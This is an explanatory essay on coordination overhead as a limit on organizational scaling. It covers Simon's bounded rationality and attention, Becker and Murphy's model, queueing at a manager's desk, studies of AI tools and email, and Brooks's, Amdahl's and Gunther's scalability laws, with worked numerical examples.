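# Coordination overhead as a limit on how organizations multiply human thinking

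## Bounded rationality, organizations and the cost of coordination

Coordination overhead is the time and effort an organization's members spend dividing work, communicating, waiting, checking and merging results instead of doing the work itself. It is one reason an organization of a hundred people rarely gets a hundred times as much thinking done as one person. The issue has recently become relevant to artificial intelligence too, because a developer can run many copies of a trained model at once. The copies have the same weights (the numbers the model learned in training), but each has its own working context.

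### What an organization adds, and what it costs

Designing a battleship is too large a task for one person. Herbert Simon, the American political scientist who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 1978, discussed this example in his book *Administrative Behavior* (1947). According to *Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations* (2019), a critical essay on the book, he took it from Oswyn Murray's 1923 account of how a battleship was planned after the First World War. The choices of guns, armour, engines and hull affect one another. Heavier guns need a larger hull, which needs stronger engines to keep its speed, and the weight of those engines leaves less for armour. This is usually called interdependence, the degree to which one person's part of a task depends on what others decide in theirs.

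Dividing the labour lets several people work on the ship at the same time and lets each of them learn one field well. Simon (1989), in *Bounded Rationality and Organizational Learning*, estimated that a world-class expert knows some 50,000 familiar units of information, give or take a factor of ten or so, and found no one in any professional field who had acquired that knowledge in less than ten years of full-time effort. If the fields did not overlap, a designer who wanted to master guns, armour, engines and hulls would therefore need at least forty years of study before starting the design.

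An organization's memory can outlast its members, but the organization loses some of it whenever someone leaves, because people keep most of it in their heads and put only a little into files and written procedures. Every newcomer therefore needs training, and how much depends on what they learned before joining. Simon contrasted the US Forest Service, which could hire graduates whom the forestry schools had already taught its values and even its procedures, with a university that tries an unusual kind of education and has to re-educate each new teacher itself.

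So the gains come with work that a lone designer would not have to do. Somebody must divide the ship's design into parts, tell the gun specialists what the hull specialists have decided, wait for the engine drawings, and identify parts that do not fit together.

### Bounded rationality and satisficing

Simon attributed the need for organizations to what he called bounded rationality. People intend to decide well, but their knowledge, ability to compute and attention are limited. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), contrasts this with the classical economic model, in which a decision-maker must know all the alternatives, know or compute the consequences of each, be certain how they value those consequences now and later, and compare them all on one consistent scale. To meet these demands, a battleship designer would have to list every possible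 ship, predict how each would fare in every future war, and rank them all.

People can satisfice instead. They set an aspiration, a level that counts as good enough, then search through alternatives and take the first one that reaches it. Experience raises aspirations where good alternatives are plentiful and lowers them where they are scarce. Simon granted that in the long run satisficing might amount to optimal choice, once one counts the effort of searching. He valued it because a real person can do it with a reasonable amount of calculation. *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing” (1933‐1947)* (Brown, 2004) traces the idea to *Administrative Behavior*. But Simon recalled that the book had described bounded rationality mostly as whatever falls short of omniscience, and that the positive account of search and satisficing came in two papers of 1955 and 1956.

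Satisficing makes a decision easier for one person. In the lecture, Simon also describes dividing a decision among many specialists and coordinating them through communication and authority. He called organizations "machinery for coping with the limits of man's abilities to comprehend and compute". *Organizations*, the book he wrote with James March in 1958, has a chapter on the cognitive limits on rationality that covers the division of work, communication and organizational structure. Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues (2019), in *60 Years of March and Simon’s Organizations*, counted more than 29,000 citations of the book, but noted that critics have found it too general and some of its propositions obvious.

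Organizations work by narrowing the decision each member has to make. Simon described a role in an organization as a set of premises for deciding rather than a set of prescribed behaviours. These premises specify where to look for information, which goals to apply and which techniques to use. A battleship's armour specialist, for example, takes the ship's size and speed as given and does not ask whether the navy needs the ship. That leaves a problem that one trained person can solve well enough. But someone else has to supply the premises, and someone has to notice when they are wrong.

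Simon had seen the drawback of this arrangement early, in a 1934–35 field study in Milwaukee, where the school board and the city's public works department ran the playgrounds together. The heads of the two bodies seemed to agree on the programme's purpose and did not appear to be fighting over territory, yet they quarrelled continually over how to split the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising play. According to economics textbooks, they should have shifted money until the last dollar did equal good in either use. Simon concluded that they couldn't, because nobody could measure what a dollar did in either use and the two men had incompatible ideas of what a playground was. One saw it as a green space in a grey city, and the other as a place where children played under adult guidance. Simon and a colleague later tested the point by giving businessmen a written case about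 a company and asking them to identify its main problem. Sales and accounting executives found a sales problem, while manufacturing executives found a problem of internal organization.

As far as Simon could see, nobody in Milwaukee was lazy or hostile. Specialists come to see the whole through their own part of it, and bringing their views together takes time, which adds to coordination overhead even when everyone means well.

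*Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* argues that Simon assumed cooperation where he should have explained it, and left out mixed motives and conflicts of interest. In the battleship case, he admired a procedure that drew on every kind of expertise without lines of authority getting in the way. The essay contrasts this with British science in the Second World War, when Frederick Lindemann interfered with Patrick Blackett's efforts to put anti-submarine warfare on a scientific footing. The criticism is fair, and it separates two problems that are easily confused. People may fail to coordinate because they cannot understand enough or because they do not want the same thing.

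### Speedup, sublinear scaling and the size exponent

Three terms make it possible to put numbers on all this.

Speedup is the time one worker needs for a task divided by the time n workers need for the same task. If one engineer would take 40 weeks to finish a set of drawings and five engineers take 10 weeks, the speedup is 40 / 10 = 4. If the work divided evenly and there were no overhead, the speedup would have been 5.

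Scaling is sublinear when output rises by a smaller factor than the number of workers. For example, a design office might double its staff from 10 people to 20 while its output rises from 100 drawings a month to 160, a factor of 1.6.

Output is proportional to n^λ, where n is the number of people and λ is the size exponent. With λ = 1, twice the people produce twice the output, and any value below 1 means sublinear scaling. With λ = 0.7, ten times the people produce 10^0.7 ≈ 5 times the output, so each person produces about half as much as before. A hundred times the people produce only about 25 times the output, and doubling the output takes 2^(1/0.7) ≈ 2.7 times the people. The 0.7 is only an example, and actual exponents have to come from experiments with groups and the records of real projects.

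### Becker and Murphy's model of team size

Adam Smith's account of the division of labour suggests that the exponent should not be below 1. In *The Wealth of Nations* he held that workers who specialize become much more productive, and that the size of the market limits how far they can specialize. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, a reprint of their 1992 article, accepted the first claim but disputed the second. They argued that the cost of combining specialists usually limits specialization long before the size of the market does.

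Their model begins with a product that requires many tasks, all of them indispensable, so the slowest task sets the output of the whole. Each worker divides the time available for a task between learning to do it and doing it. A team of n identical workers splits the tasks evenly, so each worker handles 1/n of them and has n times as long for each one. The worker can then spend more hours doing each task and, having also spent longer learning it, gets more done per hour. Total output therefore grows as n^(1+θ), where θ (theta) is a positive number that measures how strongly learning raises productivity. With θ = 0.2, ten people would produce about 16 times as much as one. If coordination were free, output per worker would keep rising with team size, and the most productive arrangement would be a single team containing everyone in the market.

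Coordination is not free, so Becker and Murphy subtract a cost. Net output per worker is

y = B(H, n) − C(n)

where B is the benefit of specialization, which rises with team size n and with general knowledge H, and C is the coordination cost per member, which also rises with n. A team should grow as long as one more member adds more to B than to C. The best size is the one at which the two additions are equal.

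To illustrate with invented numbers, let the benefit per worker be 10 × √n and the cost per worker be 0.5 × n.

| Team size | Benefit per worker | Cost per worker | Net output per worker | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 937.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 225 | 150 | 112.5 | 37.5 | 8,437.5 |
| 400 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Output per worker is highest at 100 people. Total output grows faster than headcount up to that size and more slowly beyond it. Going from 100 to 225 people multiplies headcount by 2.25 but output by only about 1.7. Past 225, each additional person lowers total output. If a better method halved the coordination cost, to 0.25 × n, output per worker would peak at 400 people instead of 100, and the peak would double from 50 to 100. In this model, lower coordination costs save time people used to spend coordinating and also make a finer division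 of labour worthwhile.

In the model, sublinear scaling begins exactly when a team passes its best size, the point of highest output per head. A pin manufacturer can avoid it by opening a second team of 100 beside the first, which doubles the number of pins made. A navy that wants one battleship design sooner cannot do this, because two separate teams would produce two designs. The same holds for much intellectual work, where the aim is one good answer and a second copy of it is worth little. In such work, an organization may keep adding people to one team well past its best size, because a second team would add little.

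Becker and Murphy give examples of how coordination costs limit specialization. Historians who each specialized in a few years would know those years better, but events spill over from one year to the next, so each historian would have to coordinate with several others. Longer, more self-contained periods reduce this need. Most pediatricians do not specialize in one childhood disease because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several doctors to find out. Becker and Murphy also use Smith's example of the pin factory, asking why the several pin factories in England did not merge and divide the work more finely if only the market limited specialization.

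These examples are only suggestive. Becker and Murphy conceded that many of them can be interpreted differently, since the pin factories may have made pins of different quality or served separate local markets. They also assumed that the coordination cost per member rises with team size, but did not measure how fast. Their definition of coordination cost is broader than coordination overhead, because it includes shirking by people who receive only a small share of the team's output, and holdups by a specialist who wants a larger share. Both are conflicts of interest of the kind that Simon's critic found missing from *Administrative Behavior*.

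Coordination overhead is one limit among several. The market can be too small, as it is for many specialists in small towns. A field may also have too little knowledge to make narrow specialties worthwhile. Becker and Murphy estimated that at most 15 percent of physicians in the nineteenth century were specialists, compared with more than 75 percent of American physicians when they wrote, and they attributed much of the change to the growth of medical knowledge. Overhead has several sources, including scarce attention and the waiting and training that underlie Brooks's law, the software engineers' rule that adding people to a late project makes it later.

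Adding people to an organization adds less than proportional thinking because of coordination overhead, C(n). Whether copies of an AI would face the same limit depends largely on where that overhead comes from. Some of it comes from the workers, who forget, leave, misunderstand one another and want different things, and copies of one model might avoid much of this. The rest comes from dividing an interdependent task into pieces, and copies would still face it, because the guns have to fit the hull even if every designer has the same mind.

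## Attention as the scarce resource in organizations

When a battleship's gun designers move a turret, the hull designers need to know. One person can write the memo in ten minutes, but everyone on the distribution list then spends a few minutes reading it instead of designing. As an organization grows, each member has more colleagues who might send memos but no more hours in the day.

### Simon's essay of 1971

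Simon (1971), in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, treated attention as something an organization has to ration, much as it rations money. Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He compared this to the way a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, because the rabbits eat it.

Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the recipient. In a passage reprinted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2015), Simon told his friends to work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. A hypothetical reader who earns $40 an hour and spends an hour reading a $3 paper bears a total cost of $43, of which the cover price is only 7 percent. Inside an organization, a sender who ignores the time recipients spend reading will send too much.

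Organizations can easily mistake a shortage of attention for a shortage of transmission capacity. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, quotes Simon's example of a foreign office whose teletypes fell behind on incoming dispatches whenever a lot was happening in the world. The office replaced them with much faster line printers, but apparently nobody asked whether the officials who read the dispatches, including the foreign minister, could handle the larger volume.

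Simon proposed testing whether a new computer system or organizational unit takes in more information that others used to receive than it sends out, because otherwise it does not reduce the demand on everyone else's attention. *Information and Attention*, an essay on the talk, quotes him on two ways to do this. A system can store information that others would otherwise have to receive, or condense information into a form that takes fewer hours to read. Simon wanted designers to start from how much a system would allow the rest of the organization to ignore, whereas they usually start from what it will supply.

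Suppose five managers each used to read ten site reports a month, at half an hour per report, for a total of 25 hours. Now an analyst spends eight hours reading the reports and writing a summary, which each manager reads in 12 minutes, so the total falls to nine hours. But if the managers had never read the site reports, the summary would add nine hours of work and save none, though it might still be worth having if it improved their decisions.

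A dashboard of live figures tends to fail the test because people check it even when nothing has happened. If 40 managers each look at one for five minutes every morning, they spend more than three hours a day on it in total. An alert that goes to one manager when a figure leaves its normal range would pass, provided somebody used to watch the figures by hand.

Mailing lists take up even more attention. A message that takes five minutes to write takes 300 subscribers a total of five hours to read if each spends a minute on it. A list can still save attention overall if it spares subscribers from asking the same question one by one, or if they leave the daily messages unread and search the archive when they need something.

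The test measures hours but not lost information, so a mail filter that deleted everything would pass. Karl Deutsch, a political scientist who replied to Simon's talk, argued for some redundancy, so that a single bottleneck could not eliminate something important. Having two officials read the same dispatch takes more attention, but it protects the office against one official's mistake. Martin Shubik, an economist on the same panel, pointed out that too much detail can also do harm, because it is easy to swindle stockholders with accounts and footnotes they cannot understand.

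### A queue at a manager's desk

Scarce attention also makes other people wait. Suppose a manager can settle 10 questions a day on average, and that *a* questions a day reach her at random moments. The mean time from a question's arrival to her answer, in working days, is

mean time = 1 / (10 − a)

| Questions arriving per day | Share of her day taken up | Mean time to an answer | Average number of questions on her desk |
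|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |

The formula follows from two relations between W, the mean time to an answer, and L, the average number of questions on her desk. A new question has an average of L others ahead of it, and each question, including the new one, takes a tenth of a day, so W = (L + 1)/10. If *a* questions arrive each day and each stays for an average of W days, there are on average L = aW questions on her desk. Substituting the second relation into the first gives 10W = aW + 1, so W = 1/(10 − a).

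Going from 8 questions a day to 9.5 adds 19 percent to the manager's work and quadruples the wait for an answer. A question takes 48 minutes of her eight-hour day on average, but at 9.5 questions a day it takes two days to come back, and it spends almost all of that time waiting its turn. She looks fully employed while up to 19 colleagues wait for her. At 10 or more questions a day the backlog grows without limit, which is one reason the number of subordinates matters.

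The formula assumes that questions arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that the time each one takes varies at random, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). It also assumes that she works alone and answers in order of arrival, that nobody gives up, and that the pattern has lasted long enough for the pile to settle around its average. Questions wait because their arrivals and answering times vary. If they arrived at even intervals and each took exactly a tenth of a day, none would wait, even at 9.5 a day. If they arrived at random but each still took a tenth of a day, the mean time at 9.5 a day would be about one day instead of two.

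Actual waits can be longer or shorter than these assumptions imply. Questions come in bursts before deadlines, which makes the waits longer. People who expect to wait two days may guess instead of asking, which shortens the queue but can lead to engine and hull designs that don't match.

Interruptions also lengthen the mean time to an answer. If the effort of resuming work after each one lowers her capacity from 10 questions a day to 9.5, the mean time at 9 arrivals a day doubles from one day to two. An assistant can shorten it. If she can answer 10 questions a day and receives 9.5, an assistant who settles 1.5 of them cuts the mean time from two days to half a day. In Simon's terms, the assistant is a good condenser as long as settling those questions doesn't create new ones for her.

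### How chief executives spend their time

Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School tracked 27 chief executives of companies with average annual revenue of $13.1 billion. Executive assistants recorded the executives' time in 15-minute blocks for three months, according to Fortune (2018). The executives worked 62.5 hours a week and spent 61 percent of that time face to face with other people. They averaged 37 meetings a week, which took up 72 percent of their working time, according to Associations Now (2018). That comes to 45 hours, or about 73 minutes a meeting, and leaves 17.5 hours a week for everything else. Most of their stretches of time alone lasted an hour or less.

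The sample is small and unusual. According to a summary of the study by MGMA, an association of medical practice managers, all 27 had taken part in Harvard's workshop for new chief executives. The figures are therefore weak evidence about middle managers or small firms. Porter and Nohria held that chief executives need time with each group they deal with to give direction and gather information, so the 45 hours were not wasted. Coordination is a large part of what a company pays its chief executive to do. But a company that doubles its staff still has one chief executive, with the same number of hours.

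Bandiera, Prat and colleagues used a far larger sample in *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, with diary data on 1,114 chief executives in Brazil, France, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey drew manufacturing firms at random from a company database in 2011 and 2013. An algorithm identified two types of executive from their behaviour. "Leaders" held high-level meetings that brought several functions together, while "managers" met individually with people from core functions.

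Firms that hired leaders performed better, and a new chief executive took three years to make a difference. Bandiera and colleagues estimated that the gap came from some firms employing the wrong type of chief executive for their needs, not from leaders being better for every firm. On this evidence, hours spent in meetings are a poor guide to how well an executive uses scarce attention. It also matters who attends, and the best choice of attendees differs between firms.

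### Messages and interruptions

Managers' working days were fragmented before email. In 1973, the management scholar Henry Mintzberg wrote that managers' activities were marked by "brevity, variety and discontinuity", a judgment that IESE's *Time check* (2019) cites alongside Porter and Nohria's results. Bandiera and colleagues, who list Mintzberg among the forerunners of their own work, report that he had studied five chief executives.

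Software now records the interruptions of very large numbers of office workers, but the companies that publish the records also sell products meant to help with the problem. In 2025 Microsoft published figures from the activity data its office programs send back, covering the period up to February of that year. The average worker received 117 emails a day, most of them skimmed in under a minute, and 153 messages each weekday on Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program. Emails with more than 20 recipients had risen by 7 percent in a year, while one-to-one email threads had fallen by 5 percent. By Simon's test that is a change for the worse, because each mass email uses the attention of many people at once.

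Microsoft also announced that employees are interrupted every two minutes by a meeting, email or notification. According to its method note, this figure covers only the 20 percent of users who receive the most interruptions and spreads them over an eight-hour day, so it should not be taken to describe a typical employee. It is also hard to reconcile with the average worker's 117 emails and 153 chat messages a day, which add up to 270, almost the same as the 275 interruptions Microsoft gives for the busiest fifth. The two sets of figures probably rest on different samples or definitions.

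ActivTrak's *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026) comes from another vendor, which sells employee-monitoring software. It covers 163,638 employees at 1,111 companies from 2023 to 2025. Over those years, the average stretch of focused work fell from 14 minutes 23 seconds to 13 minutes 7 seconds, and time spent collaborating rose by 34 percent, to 52 minutes a day. But the share of employees at risk of burnout fell to 5 percent, and productive hours, as ActivTrak defines them, rose by 5 percent.

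Message counts show the demand on attention, but neither dataset measures how much work the interruptions displace. A message that someone ignores until lunch disrupts almost nothing, while one that interrupts a difficult calculation may set them back by far more than the minute spent reading it.

### Filters, search and AI summaries

Simon wrote before email filters, web search and language models. One objection is that if software can read a hundred messages and pass on the three that matter, abundant information need not use up human attention. This objection is consistent with his theory, since such software is the condenser he asked for. The dispute is over whether actual tools take in more information than they pass on.

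*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence, from an experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI tool built into their email, documents and video meetings. The firms were supposed to maintain this assignment for six months, but some workers in the other half obtained Copilot licences anyway. Before the experiment the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email and 5.2 hours in Teams meetings.

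Access to Copilot cut email time by an average of 1.3 hours a week across everyone chosen to receive it, including those who hardly used it. For workers who used it in at least half of the weeks, the estimated cut was 3.6 hours, or 31 percent. They replied to about as many email conversations as before, and about as quickly, so they were not simply neglecting their mail. They also gained almost four hours a week of "concentration time", blocks of at least half an hour without email during the working day.

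Meeting time did not change, even though workers used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues considered two explanations. Better notes and summaries might make meetings more useful, so that people moved more work into them and used up the time saved. Alternatively, meetings might be harder to change than email habits, because everyone in a meeting has to agree to shorten it. They found more support for the second explanation. Time in recurring meetings stayed the same, and the clearest change in behaviour was that workers with access were slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early, which a person can do alone.

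*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) analyzed over 6,000 workers at 56 firms during the same early rollout. It reported a smaller saving, half an hour less reading email each week, and no similar reduction in meetings. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), a survey of developers, over 90 percent saw no change in the number of meetings they had or the time they spent in them, whether or not they used AI often. Roughly four in five also saw no change in the time they spent answering email, though one participant credited an AI inbox search with saving at least an hour a week.

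The email savings warrant caution. Three of the four researchers on the Copilot experiment worked for Microsoft, which sells the tool, although random assignment makes the result more credible than an ordinary vendor's claim. The way they measured time may also exaggerate the savings. An email session ended only when a worker had gone 15 minutes without opening another message, so someone who opened one every ten minutes could appear to be on email all morning. Copilot users grouped their email into fewer sessions, which may explain part of the measured drop. Checking email less often would still reduce interruptions, but it doesn't necessarily mean workers spent less time reading.

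Newer data seem to show the opposite. ActivTrak's *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026) compares 10,584 workers in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. Time spent on email rose by 104 percent, time on chat and messaging rose by 145 percent, and no category of work took less time. *AI promised supreme productivity, but it’s actually straining workloads for employees* (Burleigh, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that "AI does not reduce workloads".

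The figures do not justify so firm a statement. ActivTrak gives no comparison group for email and chat, and people may start using AI just when their work is growing. The increases are also suspiciously large. Every category rose by at least 27 percent, which would lengthen a workday of 8 hours 44 minutes to about 11 hours if the categories covered all of it. Yet the average workday across ActivTrak's full sample became 2 percent shorter between 2023 and 2025. Perhaps the categories covered only a small part of the day, or the software recorded more of it later. A more useful finding is that daily focus time fell by 9 percent among AI users and hardly changed among non-users, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

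Workers' reports about their own time are also mixed. In Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), 66 percent of 20,000 surveyed AI users said AI had let them spend more time on high-value work. Burleigh describes a Boston Consulting Group study in which people with up to three AI tools reported being more efficient, while people with four or more reported a sharp drop. Overseeing the tools was tiring, and it becomes more tiring when people have to review the work of AI agents.

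The Copilot experiment could not have detected what happens to a worker's email when most colleagues also use AI to write it. At the median, only about 12 percent of a worker's close colleagues had the tool, which usually meant one person. Workers could use AI to read their mail, but most of the people writing to them still had to type it. Even in teams with more licences than the median, only 37 percent of close colleagues had access on average.

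*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) argues that typing used to keep messages short because it took effort. Once AI removes most of that effort, each worker saves time by using it and has no incentive to stop, because the extra reading falls on the recipients, as in Simon's account of information. The paper argues this without measuring how much longer or more numerous messages have become.

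In this queue, a small increase in mail would cancel the shorter waits that AI makes possible. Suppose AI summaries save the manager 5 of the 48 minutes that each question takes. Her capacity rises from 10 questions a day to about 11.2, and with 9.5 arriving, the mean time to an answer falls from two days to about 0.6. If her colleagues use the same tools to send her 10.7 questions a day, about 13 percent more, the wait returns to roughly two days. She is answering more questions, so the organization has gained something if the extra ones are worth asking. If people send them only because they have become easy to write, she works faster but her colleagues wait as long as before.

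## Brooks's law: sequential steps, training and communication

Managers often add people to projects that fall behind schedule. Fred Brooks did so in the 1960s while running the development of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers, and he later concluded that the extra programmers had delayed it further. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975), a book of essays on software projects, he generalized this into what he called Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He introduced the law with the words "Oversimplifying outrageously".

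OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966, and at its peak more than 1,000 people worked on it. The project needed written specifications of everything its users would see. The manager of architecture had ten good people who could write them in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The manager of the control program had 150 people who would otherwise sit idle, and he promised to finish on time. Brooks gave him the job. The 150 finished three months late, so they took as long as the ten architects would have, and their specifications were much worse. Brooks estimated that the lack of a unified design added a year to debugging.

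Brooks blamed the man-month, the unit managers use for planning. Three people working for four months cost the same as twelve people working for one month, but the two teams get the same amount done only if the work can be divided among people who don't need to communicate, as picking cotton can. In software, some steps have to wait for others, people have to talk to one another, and newcomers need training.

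### Sequential steps and Amdahl's law

Brooks thought many software tasks can't be sped up by adding people, because debugging proceeds one step after another. He compared them to pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. His rule of thumb was to schedule a third of the time for planning, a sixth for coding, a quarter for testing the components and a quarter for testing the whole system. If extra programmers could speed up only the coding, even an unlimited number would shorten the schedule by at most a sixth, a speedup of 1.2 times. People can also share some of the planning and testing, but they can't test the whole system until its components exist.

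Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, made a similar argument about processors in 1967. Let σ (sigma) be the share of a job that workers can only do in sequence, and suppose the rest divides evenly among n workers. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, writes Amdahl's law as

speedup = n / (1 + σ(n − 1))

The set of drawings from the first section would take one engineer 40 weeks. Suppose one person has to spend the first two of those weeks choosing the ship's overall dimensions before anyone can draw anything, so σ = 2/40 = 0.05. Five engineers then need 2 + 38/5 = 9.6 weeks, a speedup of 4.2. Forty engineers need 2 + 38/40 = 2.95 weeks, a speedup of 13.6. No number of engineers can finish in less than two weeks, so the speedup can never exceed 40/2 = 20, which is 1/σ.

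This calculation assumes a job of fixed size, but it doesn't assume that the engineers are forgetful, badly managed or human. Gunther also gives a version by John Gustafson, in which the work that can be shared grows with the number of workers. The speedup is then σ + (1 − σ)n, or about 38 for 40 workers, and it keeps growing without limit as workers are added. Gustafson's version fits the pin manufacturer from the first section, and Amdahl's fits the navy.

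In real projects, people have to wait for earlier work at many points, whereas Amdahl's law treats the sequential part as a single block. Madachy's *Software Process Concurrence* describes a project by how much work people can do at each point, given what they have finished. In a ten-storey building, finishing the first floor allows work to start only on the second. Translating an existing program into another programming language is close to the opposite extreme, since almost every piece can start on the first day and only the final assembly has to wait.

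Most software lies in between. Madachy uses the invented example of a website where employees look up their personnel records. Its designers cannot design a part until someone has defined what that part should do.

| Definition work finished | Design work that can be done by then |
|---|---|
| 30% | 11% |
| 55% | 26% |
| 75% | 57% |
| 85% | 79% |
| 95% | 89% |

If a manager doubled the number of designers when 30 percent of the definition work was finished, twice as many people would share the same 11 percent of the design. Madachy points out that in a model with only staff and productivity, a project with enough staff could finish in almost no time. The table also shows that the timing matters, because the same designers would have far more to do once three quarters of the definition work was finished.

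### The Universal Scalability Law

Under Amdahl's law, extra workers eventually become useless but never do any harm, so it cannot explain why a late project would become later. Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, added a term that can. He first published the result in 1993 as the "super serial" model, according to Performance Dynamics' *How to Quantify Scalability*, and now calls it the Universal Scalability Law:

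relative output = n / (1 + σ(n − 1) + κn(n − 1))

The new coefficient, κ (kappa), measures the extra work of keeping copies of the same information consistent. Processors that each hold a copy of a seat map have to exchange updates, or two of them will sell the same seat. Likewise, an armour designer who works from last week's hull drawings will produce plates that don't fit.

With σ = 0.05 and κ = 0.002, both chosen only for illustration, the 40-week job goes as follows.

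| Workers | Relative output, κ = 0 (Amdahl's law) | Relative output, κ = 0.002 | Weeks to finish, κ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| 22 | 10.7 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 40 | 13.6 | 6.6 | 6.1 |

Output peaks at n = √((1 − σ)/κ), which here is about 22 workers. The job takes 2 weeks of sequential work, plus 38/n weeks of shared work, plus 0.08 weeks (about three hours) for each worker after the first, because everybody has to stay consistent with one more person. The 22nd worker shortens the shared work by slightly more than 0.08 weeks, but the 23rd shortens it by slightly less, so the 23rd and every later worker delay the job.

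Gunther derived the law from a queue much like the one at the manager's desk. Suppose each engineer works alone for 19 hours and then needs one hour with the manager, so that σ = 1/(1 + 19) = 0.05. In the worst case, all n engineers arrive at once and wait their turn, and the office's output follows Amdahl's law exactly. The ceiling is 20 because the manager can see one engineer an hour, while a lone engineer would come only once every 20 hours. Suppose also that each additional engineer in the queue lengthens every consultation by 4 percent, perhaps because the manager must check each answer against what she told the others. Then κ = 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002, and the curve peaks at 22 engineers, as before.

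So output follows the same curve whether the engineers all confer in pairs or all consult an increasingly busy manager. If a company's output rose and then fell as it hired, its owners could not tell from the curve's shape alone which arrangement they had.

*Applying the Universal Scalability Law to organisations* (2015) uses the formula to explain why companies slow down as they grow. The idea is reasonable, but the formula was built for computers, where engineers can measure throughput at several sizes and fit σ and κ. An organization that doubles its staff usually changes its products, managers and customers too, so σ and κ are much harder to estimate. Gunther offers Brooks's law only as an analogy for the pairwise term.

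### Communication between pairs

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Brooks pointed out that three workers need three times as much pairwise communication as two, and four need six times as much. Meetings of three or more people add more communication. At its peak of 1,000 people, the OS/360 project had almost half a million possible pairs.

If each person in a group of n has 40 hours a week and spends one hour communicating with each colleague, everyone has 40 − (n − 1) hours left for the work itself, and the group has n(40 − (n − 1)) in total.

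| People | Possible pairs | Productive hours if everyone talks to everyone | Productive hours if each person talks to five colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 310 | 350 |
| 20 | 190 | 420 | 700 |
| 30 | 435 | 330 | 1,050 |
| 40 | 780 | 40 | 1,400 |

Suppose each person has 40 working hours and spends one of them with each colleague they need to coordinate with. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, the group gets the most done with 20 or 21 people, and 40 people together have only as many productive hours as one person working alone. But if each person needs only five colleagues, everyone has 35 hours left whatever the size of the group, and output grows in proportion to headcount. A group of a given size has the same number of possible pairs in both cases, so that number alone can't show how much coordination limits output. Brooks wrote that the effort rises with n(n −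 1)/2 *if* each part of the task needs separate coordination with every other part, a condition that people who quote the formula often leave out.

When people talk to only five colleagues each, news has to travel through intermediaries, which the table does not account for. If each person who hears of a change passes it on to four others who have not, it reaches at most 5 people in one step, 25 in two and 425 in four. In a group of 1,000, some people would hear of it only in the fifth step. For a change that affects everyone, such as a new limit on the ship's weight, this could be slow and error-prone.

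Open-source software gives some idea of how many links people use in practice. *Reassessing Brooks' Law for the Free Software Community* (Capiluppi and Adams, 2009) examined ten years of records from KDE, a large volunteer project. It linked two developers if both had changed the same file, and counted the link as stronger the more files they shared. When KDE had 50 to 230 developers, the paths between them were about half as strong as when it had around ten, which fits a project that had split into teams. Above 250 developers the paths grew stronger again, though the paper's results and conclusion differ on how much. Two people can edit the same file without talking, and the study left out email and chat, where much of the coordination must have happened.

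### Training newcomers

Brooks counted training separately because the effort it takes grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. Each has to learn the project's technology, goals, strategy and plan of work. Usually only the people already on the project can teach this, so training takes up their time as well. *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks' law* (2014) treats training as an investment, in which the project gives up some work now in return for the newcomers' work later. On a project with a deadline, this helps only if the newcomers make up for the lost work in time.

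Suppose a team of four has 12 person-months of work left, which it would finish in three months. The manager adds four people. In the first month the newcomers produce nothing and take up half of the veterans' time, so the team gets through 2 person-months of work instead of 4, and 10 remain. If all eight then work at full efficiency, they need another 10/8 = 1.25 months and finish after 2.25 months, about three weeks earlier than the original four would have.

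But eight people may not be twice as productive as four. Let e be the efficiency per head after the first month, with 1 meaning that each of the eight gets as much done as one of the original four did. The project then takes

1 + 10/(8e) months

This exceeds three months only if e is below 0.625, so Brooks's law holds for this project only if the larger team loses more than 37.5 percent of its output per head.

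Communication alone would not reduce productivity that much. At one hour a week per colleague, growing from four people to eight reduces each person's productive time from 37 hours to 33, so e = 0.89. If the newcomers also work at only half the veterans' speed after their first month, e falls to 0.67, and the project still finishes slightly early. If the veterans also keep spending a tenth of their time on training, e falls to about 0.62, and the eight people finish almost exactly when the four would have. Fairly small differences in how quickly people learn can therefore put a project on either side of the threshold.

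The amount of work left matters just as much. With e = 1, adding people saves time only if more than 6 person-months of work remain, or a month and a half for the original four. If the original team had one month to go, the addition would delay the project by a week. With six months to go, it would save more than two months. Saving time also costs money. In the first example, the company pays eight people for 2.25 months, or 18 person-months, for work the original team would have done in 12 person-months.

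Brooks's own example shows less harm from adding people than his law claims. Three people have a task that should take four months, but the first quarter of it takes them two. That leaves 9 person-months of work and two months until the deadline, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them while the other two keep working. At the end of the third month, 7 person-months of work remain for five trained people.

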